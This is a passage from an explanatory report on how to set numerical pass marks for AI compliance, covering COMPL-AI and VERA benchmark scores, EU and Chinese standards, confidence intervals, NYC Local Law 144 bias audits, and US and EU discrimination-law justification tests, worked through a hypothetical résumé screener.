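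In 2024, Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 models, all of which are now old. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. Fairness scores were lower, between 0.37 and 0.63.

The scores are now most useful for showing how an average can hide a failure on one requirement. GPT-4 Turbo got 0.71 for transparency, the average of 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability, 0.97 for disclosure and 0 for traceability. Every model got 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical signal that marks text as machine-made. The duty to mark synthetic content didn't apply in 2024, but it does now, and a provider can't make up for unmarked text with good calibration. COMPL-AI uses simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, which is a fair reason to weight them equally but doesn't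 justify letting one compensate for another.

Averages can also hide a test that doesn't work. Almost every model got full marks on the copyright and privacy benchmarks. Guldimann and colleagues call these benchmarks "largely ineffective" because, without the training data, they can only check for particular books and people's details. Leaving them out would lower GPT-4 Turbo's overall score from 0.84 to 0.80. Guldimann and colleagues accept that nobody can draw conclusions about compliance from such scores until standards exist.

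COMPL-AI is still active. By March 2026 its code page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, *COMPL-AI*) described a suite built on the Inspect evaluation framework, with "23 and growing" benchmarks and a public leaderboard, although the 2024 paper had said that a leaderboard wasn't the aim. In April LatticeFlow AI (2026), the company in the partnership, launched AI Atlas, which it describes as a public registry linking governance frameworks to ready-to-run tests. A registry makes tests easier to find, but someone still has to assess how closely each test matches the law.

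### Reading the scores

The French bank BNP Paribas uses COMPL-AI's 18 requirements in a dashboard for staff who approve language models but don't write code. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe the dashboard in *VERA*. They tested four small open models on five of the twelve measurable requirements, and all four scored 1.000 for robustness and 0.728 for privacy.

Neither figure measures differences between the models. The bank's set-up didn't expose the word probabilities that the proper robustness test needs, so VERA substituted a simpler probe, on which every model got full marks. The privacy scan checked 230 made-up banking documents and didn't test the models.

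Both scores still feed into VERA's headline number, the Trust Factor, which also includes resistance to cyberattack and toxicity. Mistral 7B got 67.0 out of 100, the highest of the four, and about 35 of those points came from the two constants. VERA marks the substitute probe as a fallback in its detailed table, but readers who look only at the headline number won't see the mark. The designers added it after a reviewer at the bank mistook a fallback score for a real measurement.

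A capability score of 0.800 means that the model passed four of five benchmarks by VERA's internal threshold, not that it was 80% accurate.

VERA also sorts results into coloured bands, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues call these boundaries "policy choices" and not properties of the Act. All four models fell in the orange middle band. If the bank had set the upper boundary at 0.65, three of them would have been green.

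Of the six requirements that have no benchmarks, VERA sends two, explainability and corrigibility, to named human reviewers and collects the three documents through forms. For the sixth, environmental impact, it measures the electricity used by the evaluation itself, which was 0.0169 kWh for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to provide the energy consumption of the model, including its training.

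A small experiment tested whether the VERA dashboard helps people read results. Ten employees answered six questions from raw files and then six similar ones using the dashboard, and correct answers rose from 27 of 60 to 42 of 60. They were also faster with the dashboard, but with so few people the difference in speed could be chance. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the gain, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff VERA is for. People did worse with the dashboard when asked how many benchmarks had run, which anyone deciding whether a score is good enough needs to know. Seven could count them from the raw log, but only three could do so from the dashboard.

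### Where a pass mark can come from

Like the bank, the résumé company has to choose its own boundaries. It can look for a pass mark in five places.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no pass mark for accuracy. US hiring guidance has a numerical test, the four-fifths rule, but it concerns gaps between groups. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark, because providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider must therefore have a number, but the Act lets the provider choose it.

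A technical standard could set the measure and pass mark for a whole industry, and would carry more weight than anything a company writes itself. The EU doesn't yet have one for accuracy and robustness.

The state of the art is another possible pass mark, since Article 8 requires providers to take it into account. Comparing a product with the state of the art can show that it is much worse than it needs to be. But when every model does badly, a model can pass by doing equally badly. In COMPL-AI, for example, every model scored zero for traceability, so a score of zero would pass. In hiring, the state of the art is also hard to establish, because vendors test on their own customers' data and their figures aren't comparable.

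The company's own claims also provide a pass mark. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. If the instructions state a recall of 70%, a new version that reaches 64% shouldn't be released with the same instructions. This check is easy to run and defend, but it can't show that 70% was appropriate, and a company that claimed only 40% would pass more easily.

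The last source is the human process that the model replaces or assists. The company could ask two recruiters to judge the same 500 applications separately. If they agree on 80% of them, a model that agrees with either recruiter about 80% of the time is performing roughly like a second recruiter. A pass mark of 95% would push the model towards copying one recruiter's quirks. For the résumé company, this source is probably the most informative because it shows what level of agreement is realistic for the task.

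The human recruiters' performance is a reasonable baseline, but matching it isn't sufficient, so the company has to ask whether it should do better. The recruiters may discriminate, in which case a model that matches them will too. A model's mistakes can also follow an applicant between employers. A recruiter who undervalues people with career breaks affects one employer's applicants, while a model that does so may reject the same person at every company that uses it.

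### Where the European standards stand

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, they missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. By late October 2026, only EN 18286, on quality management, had been published. A finished standard also takes time to have legal effect. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July, three months before the Official Journal cited it.

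The important draft for the résumé company is prEN 18229, a multi-part framework for trustworthy AI. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy and robustness among the Commission requests that the framework should answer. The drafters seem to have rearranged it since. On the *AI trustworthiness framework* project page from DIN, the German standards institute, Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency. Accuracy now has its own Part 4, and DIN gives that project a start date of 4 August 2026. The high-risk rules for hiring apply from December 2027, so the accuracy standard may come too late for the company to design around it.

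Two related drafts are further along. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, CEN members have been reviewing a draft cybersecurity standard since 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for the same kind of review that month.

It isn't clear whether any of these drafts sets a numerical pass mark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on accuracy for every sector, and mentions no pass marks. Part 4 has to cover both résumé screeners and medical scanners, so it can hardly set one accuracy figure. It will more likely set out how providers should choose a measure, test against it and report the result. That would help the company, but the company would still have to choose the pass mark.

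Makers of general-purpose models have even less guidance. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models. It points makers to a code of practice, but following the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

### China's numbers

China instead wrote numbers into its standards. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, which set out how providers should assess a service before filing it with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, followed it and took effect on 1 November 2025. Both list 31 risks, from inciting subversion of state power to gender discrimination and infringement of privacy, and an item passes if it contains none of them.

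| Check | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |
| Generated content | 1,000 test questions for each method of checking | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

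The figures are the same in both documents, but TC260-003 made them requirements, while the 2025 standard puts most of them in an appendix "for reference". It keeps two in its main text: the 90% mark for generated content, and a rule against using any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The "T" in GB/T also marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory.

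With numbers like these, as with rules in general, nobody has to debate what "appropriate" means. A provider also can't quietly lower the mark after a bad result.

The numbers still leave much to judgement. Someone must decide whether each answer harms the national image, which is part of one of the 31 risks. The provider also builds the bank of test questions, which should contain at least 2,000 questions, cover every risk and change monthly. Because 90% is easier to reach on easy questions, much of the judgement has moved from setting the pass mark to choosing the questions.

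A single pass rate also treats all failures alike. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on gender discrimination, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25. A service could fail all of these and still score 97.5%. The pass marks are also more lenient than the absolute duties in the main text. Providers must refuse all plainly extreme questions, yet a service that answers one in twenty of them passes the reference test.

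TC260-003 left some room for judgement. A provider that used a different measure with the same safety effect could explain it and supply proof, though the report would still record "does not conform" for that provision, with the reasons attached. If the provider prepared the report itself, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign it.

### How much a pass rate can prove

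The Chinese test methods compare the measured rate directly with the mark, as if a sample gave the exact answer. It doesn't, and the résumé company's robustness test can show how much difference that makes. Suppose the company alters 500 résumés once each, and 465 keep their score within three points. The pass rate is 93%, but another 500 résumés would give a slightly different figure. The usual estimate of that uncertainty, for a pass rate p and n trials, is:

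```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
       = 1.96 × √( 0.93 × 0.07 / 500 )
       ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points
```

This gives a 95% interval of about 90.8% to 95.2%. If the company repeated the exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The result clears a pass mark of 90% but doesn't securely clear one of 92%, because a true rate of 91% could plausibly have produced the observed 93%. The Wilson interval, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%, gives 90.4% to 94.9% and leads to the same conclusions.

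The company would need 472 passes out of 500 for the lower bound of the Wilson interval to exceed 92%. If the pass rate stayed at 93%, the company would need about 2,800 trials.

The simple formula doesn't work when nothing fails, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose the company sends 300 damaged files through the screener, and each time the screener reports an error instead of inventing a score. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). So the true rate could still be nearly 1%. For an employer that receives 20,000 damaged files over the years, that could mean about 200 people with a meaningless score. In general, after n trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 divided by n.

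The same arithmetic applies to the Chinese pass marks. If the test questions are a fair sample, a service whose true pass rate is 89% will reach 90% on 1,000 of them about one time in six. Given three separate samples, it has about a 42% chance of passing at least once, so a rule about retests matters as much as the mark. Results from small samples are much less certain. Quériaux and colleagues mention a disclosure score of 0.50 that rested on ten responses. If five of the ten were right, the confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%.

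The company has to decide who bears the risk from this uncertainty. If only the measured rate has to reach the pass mark, some models that are slightly too weak will pass, and applicants will bear the consequences. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach the mark means that some adequate models will fail and the company will pay for bigger tests. This second rule seems better for a duty that protects people who never agreed to the risk, at least where the company can afford more test data.

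A confidence interval doesn't correct for a poor sample. Testing ten altered copies of each of 50 résumés doesn't produce 500 independent trials, and results from engineers' résumés are weak evidence of how the model treats nurses.

### Declaring the number

Some lawyers would object to setting a numerical pass mark at all. They would argue that legislators chose "appropriate" so that courts could weigh circumstances nobody foresaw, and that any number removes that flexibility. They would also expect developers to work towards whatever the number measures and neglect the rest. The evidence above gives this objection some support. COMPL-AI's averages hid a complete failure on traceability, and a service can pass the Chinese test while failing every question about gender discrimination.

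Even when a legal standard is open, a company has to decide whether to release its model. If it releases one with a 93% pass rate, it has accepted 93% as good enough. If nobody wrote down a pass mark, the company probably chose one after seeing the result, and a customer, a regulator or a rejected applicant has nothing definite to challenge. Article 9 also requires thresholds to be set in advance, which suggests that the Act's drafters saw no conflict between an open standard and a number declared by the provider.

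The reply is stronger than the objection, provided that the company treats the number as its own reading of the law. A court may still decide that 90% wasn't enough. The examples of distortion are mostly arguments against a single average, and the cure for that is to set separate marks for separate harms. For robustness, the company's pattern might look like this:

| Part | Robustness in the résumé screener |
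|---|---|
| Legal duty | An appropriate level of robustness (Article 15). |
| Interpretation | Changes in layout or spelling that wouldn't matter to a recruiter shouldn't move a score by more than three points. This covers text files in English and German. |
| Check | A script alters 500 résumés once each and scores both versions. Every release gets a new random sample, drawn from all the occupations the product covers. |
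| Pass mark | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 90%, and no score moves by more than 20 points. |
| Evidence | The results, the sample and the interval, with a signed note that gives the reasons for three points, 20 points and 90%. The note must be older than the test. |
| Response to failure | The release gate holds the model back. Engineers fix it and test it on a fresh sample, and the company records every attempt. |

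The 90% pass mark might come from a trial in which recruiters rated the same résumés in two layouts and changed their minds about one in ten. If the company later finds the mark too strict or too lenient, it can change it for future releases, with new reasons and a new signature, but it shouldn't change the mark for a model that has just failed.

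## Measuring unequal outcomes between groups

Discrimination law is about differences between groups, so a check for discrimination has to compare how the screener treats each group. A robustness check, by contrast, can treat all applicants as one population.

The comparison starts with each group's selection rate. Suppose an employer runs the screener on 1,000 applications and invites everyone above a certain score to interview. If 180 of the 600 men and 90 of the 400 women advance, the selection rates are 30% for men and 22.5% for women. The women's impact ratio is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. At the men's rate, 120 women would have advanced instead of 90.

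### The four-fifths rule

US employers often judge such a ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC plans to withdraw those guidelines. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a hiring practice's harmful effect on a group. They generally don't treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold. If six more women had advanced, it would have been exactly 0.80.

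The same paragraph of the guidelines has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive made the pool of women or minority applicants unusual. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

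Software developers tend to apply the four-fifths rule's ratio without its exceptions. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many efforts to make models fair cite the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. It is a poor measure when most people are selected. An employer that advances 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83, which passes, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

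The guidelines also affect which stage of hiring to measure. Agencies normally look first at the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they don't usually examine the parts. An employer whose interviews favour women might therefore avoid agency scrutiny of a screener that disfavours them. But this policy only covers how the agencies use their discretion, and it doesn't stop a rejected applicant from suing over the screener. The résumé company also can't see its customers' interviews, so it should measure the stage its product controls.

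### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

Some gap between men and women will appear in almost any sample by luck. A significance test asks how surprising the observed gap would be if the screener really advanced both groups at the same rate. The usual version divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample:

```
pooled rate p  = (180 + 90) / (600 + 400) = 0.27
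standard error = √( p × (1 − p) × (1/600 + 1/400) ) ≈ 0.0287
z              = (0.300 − 0.225) / 0.0287 ≈ 2.6
```

If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 1% of samples. By convention, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time.

The ratio has its own margin of error, which is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

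```
standard error of ln(ratio) = √( 1/90 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600 ) ≈ 0.112
95% interval                = 0.75 × e^(± 1.96 × 0.112) ≈ 0.60 to 0.93
```

For these 1,000 applicants, the four-fifths rule and the significance test both indicate a problem. They can give different results when the employer has far fewer or far more applicants.

| Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
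|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 | 90 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 36 of 120 | 18 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.46 to 1.22 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| 18,000 of 60,000 | 11,400 of 40,000 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 5.1 | No | Yes |

With 200 applicants the ratio is still 0.75, but the interval is so wide that the screener might favour women. The four-fifths rule raises many false alarms at this sample size. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups didn't differ. In the résumé example, if 120 men and 80 women all had the same 27% chance of advancing, one sex's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about a third of the time. With 600 men and 400 women, that would happen in only about 4% of samples.

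With 100,000 applicants, the significance test will almost certainly detect a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but it doesn't measure whether a gap of that size matters. At the men's rate, 600 more women would have been interviewed, which is a lot of people, although each woman's chance was only slightly lower than a man's.

A release gate that used only the significance test would also give the company a reason to test on fewer applicants, since that could make almost any gap statistically insignificant. A gate that used only the ratio would block harmless models by chance and let through models whose small gaps affect hundreds of people.

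It makes more sense to use both the ratio and the significance test, and to give the gate three possible results. The model passes if the lower end of the ratio's interval is at least 0.80 and z is within 1.96 of zero. If the gap is significant, the model goes to a reviewer, whatever the ratio. If the gap isn't significant but the interval extends below 0.80, the result is "not enough data", and the company has to find more applications before it releases the model. In the examples with 1,000 and 100,000 applicants, the model would go to a reviewer, though the gap is much more worrying in the first. In the example with 200 applicants, the result would be "not enough data".

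With a selection rate of 27% and the same mix of men and women, the company would need about 870 applicants to satisfy this rule, even if the sample showed exactly equal rates. A small employer won't get that many for one vacancy, but the company can combine applications from several customers.

### How Local Law 144 works

New York City has made the impact ratio part of a legal duty. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bans the use of certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless they have had a "bias audit" within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. For an employer that uses the résumé screener, the process runs like this:

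1. The employer decides whether its use of the screener falls under the law.
2. It hires an independent auditor, who may have no financial stake in the employer or the result.
3. The auditor sorts applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.
4. The auditor calculates a rate for each group and divides it by the highest group's rate.
5. The employer publishes a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool.

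The first step gives employers a lot of freedom. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews everyone above a certain score is covered. A competitor that buys the same screener but describes the score as one of several equally weighted factors can claim that it isn't covered. The duty applies to employers and employment agencies but not vendors, so the résumé company doesn't have to commission an audit itself.

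The city took its groups from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC. The report has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, which combine into 14 intersections such as Asian women. A complete audit therefore has 23 rates. The city may have to redefine the groups, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report.

The fourth step depends on what the tool produces. If it selects people, the auditor uses the selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Using the median makes audits easier to standardise, since employers choose different cut-offs, but it can badly misrepresent what happens to applicants. Suppose 306 of the 600 men and 194 of the 400 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 51% and 48.5%, and the published ratio is 0.95.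 But the employer interviews only the top 27%, where women are scarcer, and the ratio of selection rates is still 0.75.

The law gives priority to historical data, which comes from real use of the tool. Employers with the same vendor can pool their historical data, so an audit posted on one employer's website may include very little of that employer's own data. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use test data, which is any other data.

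Auditors can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Excluding tiny groups is reasonable because their rates are unstable, but a percentage is the wrong way to set the limit. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a 1.9% group has 1,900 people, which is plenty for a useful estimate, while a 5% group among 200 applicants has only ten.

Finally, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply fully with this law, though anyone suing under the other laws could use that ratio as evidence.

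### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, the first large study of compliance, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, but didn't submit applications. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

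Nobody outside an employer can tell whether it uses a covered tool, so Wright and colleagues reject the conclusion that the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole city.

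Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a discrimination suit that uses a published ratio as evidence could cost far more than the highest possible fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

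Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier finding could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios, because an audit with 23 ratios has many chances to contain a low one. If nine in 386 were the typical rate and the ratios were independent, about 40% of complete audits would include at least one below 0.8. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

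The quality of the audits varied greatly. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest didn't make clear what they had used. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces similar results for every group, however the tool behaves. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. It means the auditor divided by the rate of a group that wasn't the highest, which makes every other group's ratio look better. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

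### Whether the city enforces the law

For the first two years, the department hardly enforced the law. In June 2025 its head, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said that it had received no new resources when the city passed the law, and that few people had complained.

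The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

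The small number of complaints was also weak evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, but declined to investigate all the potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out Local Law 144 audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

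Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have been publicly reported yet, but an employer would be unwise to plan on that continuing.

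### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

All these calculations require each applicant's sex and race, which many applicants don't disclose. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% had some missing data, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates that a group could have. They assumed that all x applicants with missing data belonged to that group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

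```
selected / (applied + x)  ≤  selection rate  ≤  (selected + x) / (applied + x)
```

Suppose 100 more people apply through the screener without giving their sex. If all 100 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 90 out of 500 to 190 out of 500. Dividing by the men's 30% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. The company can get a narrower range because it knows how many of the 100 advanced. If 27 did, the ratio could be as low as 0.58, if those 27 were men and the other 73 were women, or as high as 1.02, if the 27 were women and the 73 were men. Missing data on 9% of applicants can therefore leave it unclear whether women are at a serious disadvantage or none at all.

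Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that reality is rarely that extreme. Under their formula, 70% of the published ratios they could test might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That milder assumption may also be wrong, since people who expect discrimination have more reason to leave the question blank.

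A company can also use software to guess people's sex from their first names, and their race from their surnames and home neighbourhoods. This fills gaps in the data but adds errors, and random errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the company infers the sex of all 1,000 original applicants and gets 10% of the men and 10% of the women wrong, regardless of whether they advanced. The group labelled as women now contains 360 women and 60 men, of whom 99 advanced, or 23.6%. The group labelled as men contains 540 men and 40 women, of whom 171 advanced, or 29.5%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to just under 0.80, though the screener hasn't changed. An ordinary confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it accounts only for random variation in sampling.

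Errors that aren't random can push the ratio either way. If the screener marks down applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic group, the inference software will identify those applicants but miss members of the group with more common names. The estimated gap will be larger than the real one. Inferred data can help decide where to look, but the company should test the inference on applicants who stated their sex and race, and report the error rates next to the ratio.

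Asking applicants directly is better, if they trust whoever is asking. EU data protection law makes it hard for employers to collect information such as ethnicity from job applicants. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked out an alternative with InfoJobs, a large European job platform. After candidates learn the outcome of their application, an independent third party asks them to volunteer the information. The third party and the company then calculate the group rates together on encrypted data, so the company never learns any individual's answer.

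This removes the need to guess, but volunteers may be few and may differ from the people who decline. InfoJobs' staff therefore wanted the system to recommend a minimum number of candidates per group and show how reliable each result was. Answers that arrive after the hiring decision are useful for monitoring a model already in use, but they can't help with the release of a new one.

### The check as a compliance pattern

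Before writing its own check, the company must account for the number of comparisons. If it adopts the 23 groups from Local Law 144, it will compare 20 of them with the group that has the highest rate in their category. At the usual 5% level, an even-handed screener would fail at least one of 20 independent comparisons about 64% of the time. These comparisons overlap, so the true figure will differ, but rejecting a model after any single failure would often mean rejecting an even-handed one. Sending the model to a reviewer is more proportionate, provided that the reviewer can ask for more data and can't discard the data that raised the alarm.

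Small groups cause the opposite difficulty. At a selection rate of 27%, a group with fewer than about 210 applicants can't pass the 0.80 mark, however large the other groups are. The company shouldn't count such a group as a pass or drop it from the results without saying so.

| Part | Group outcomes in the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Employers may not use a practice that puts a sex or racial group at a disadvantage without adequate justification (Title VII, the New York City Human Rights Law, and EU and German discrimination law). |
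| Interpretation | The screener should advance every group at a similar rate, at the cut-offs that employers really use. A gap is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove discrimination. |
| Check | A script scores a fresh sample of past applications whose authors stated their sex and race. For each group, it calculates the selection rate, impact ratio, 95% interval and z at three common cut-offs and at the median. It also counts the applicants with missing data and calculates how far they could move each ratio. |
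| Pass mark | The lower end of every interval is at least 0.80, and every z is within 1.96. A group that is too small to pass gets the result "not enough data". |
| Evidence | The script's output with all counts, the model version, the source of the sample, and a signed note giving the reasons for 0.80 and for the cut-offs. The note must be older than the test. |
| Response to failure | The release gate holds the model back. If a gap is significant, engineers look for its cause and a lawyer assesses whether the employer could justify it. If data is short, the company adds new applications to the old ones and analyses them together. Releasing a model with untested groups requires a named manager's signature and a date for the next attempt. |

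As the 1978 guidelines are phased out, the company could defend the 0.80 in this table as a convention that auditors still use, which lets customers compare its results with published audits. That argument is modest, which is one reason to send significant gaps to a reviewer even when the ratio is well above 0.80. The argument is weaker still in Germany because EU discrimination law has no equivalent number.

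A New York employer can't use this check as its Local Law 144 audit because the company that sells the screener isn't independent. But the company can improve that audit by giving the auditor the results at each employer's actual cut-off. The law doesn't require anyone to publish those results.

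## Deciding whether an unequal outcome is unlawful

The release gate would send the résumé screener to a reviewer because its impact ratio for women is 0.75 and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The reviewer doesn't know why women advance at a lower rate, or whether an employer could justify it. The screener might, for example, give low scores to people without a forklift licence, which fewer women than men hold. An employer filling warehouse jobs could probably defend that, but one hiring accountants couldn't, even if the impact ratio were the same in both cases.

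### How US courts test a justification

According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), a disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The rejected applicant shows that a hiring practice causes a disparity, usually with statistics if the practice is an automated system.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
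3. The applicant can still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity.

The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, at the second step. Employees who had started before the company required a diploma and a test score were doing the same jobs well without them.

The résumé company would struggle at the same point, because its accuracy figure measures only agreement with past recruiters, who may have discriminated. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that built an admissions program in the 1980s from its staff's earlier decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, just as the staff had. To defend the screener, an employer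 would need evidence that high scorers do the job better, or at least that the job requires the qualities that raise a score. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would make this much easier for employers, but courts don't have to follow it.

### How EU courts test a justification

In the EU, the applicant has to show that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". The burden of proof then moves to the employer, who can either deny that the practice caused the disadvantage or justify the practice. The leading case on justification is *Bilka*, in which a German department store had excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The EU's Court of Justice held that the employer's chosen means must "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and be appropriate and necessary for meeting that need (quoted in Wachter, Mittelstadt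 and Russell, 2020, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*).

For the screener, the legitimate aim might be to find capable candidates among thousands of applications. The score is appropriate if it helps recruiters find them. Necessity is harder to show. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023), the employer has to prove that no other means would achieve the aim and that the practice does the least harm possible. An employer probably can't rely on business convenience alone.

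In Germany, the employer has to show that no better alternative exists, whereas under US law the applicant has to prove that one does. The employer will therefore want the résumé company's records of the alternatives it tried. Withholding them could hurt the employer's case, because Wachter and colleagues note that refusing to provide relevant information can be enough to shift the burden of proof.

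An employer accused of direct discrimination cannot rely on any of this, because direct discrimination is lawful only where legislation expressly permits it, for example when a job has a genuine occupational requirement.

### Why a program can't give the verdict

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law depends too much on context to automate. The directives use general language and leave judges to decide whom a practice affects, which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage must be and what evidence counts. Judges answer these questions differently across cases and countries, and EU law is designed to let them, so a fixed metric with a fixed threshold can't reproduce their decisions. Wachter and colleagues also object that a developer who writes a threshold into code is making a political choice about how much inequality to tolerate. They think only courts, legislators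 and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make that choice.

The case law supports the first part of this argument. In *Schnorbus*, the Court of Justice needed no statistics to see that a preference for people who had done military service disadvantaged women, since Germany conscripted only men. In *Bilka*, the store's statistics showed that women were 72% of its workforce and received 81.3% of its pensions, but the Court looked only at the people left out of the pension scheme.

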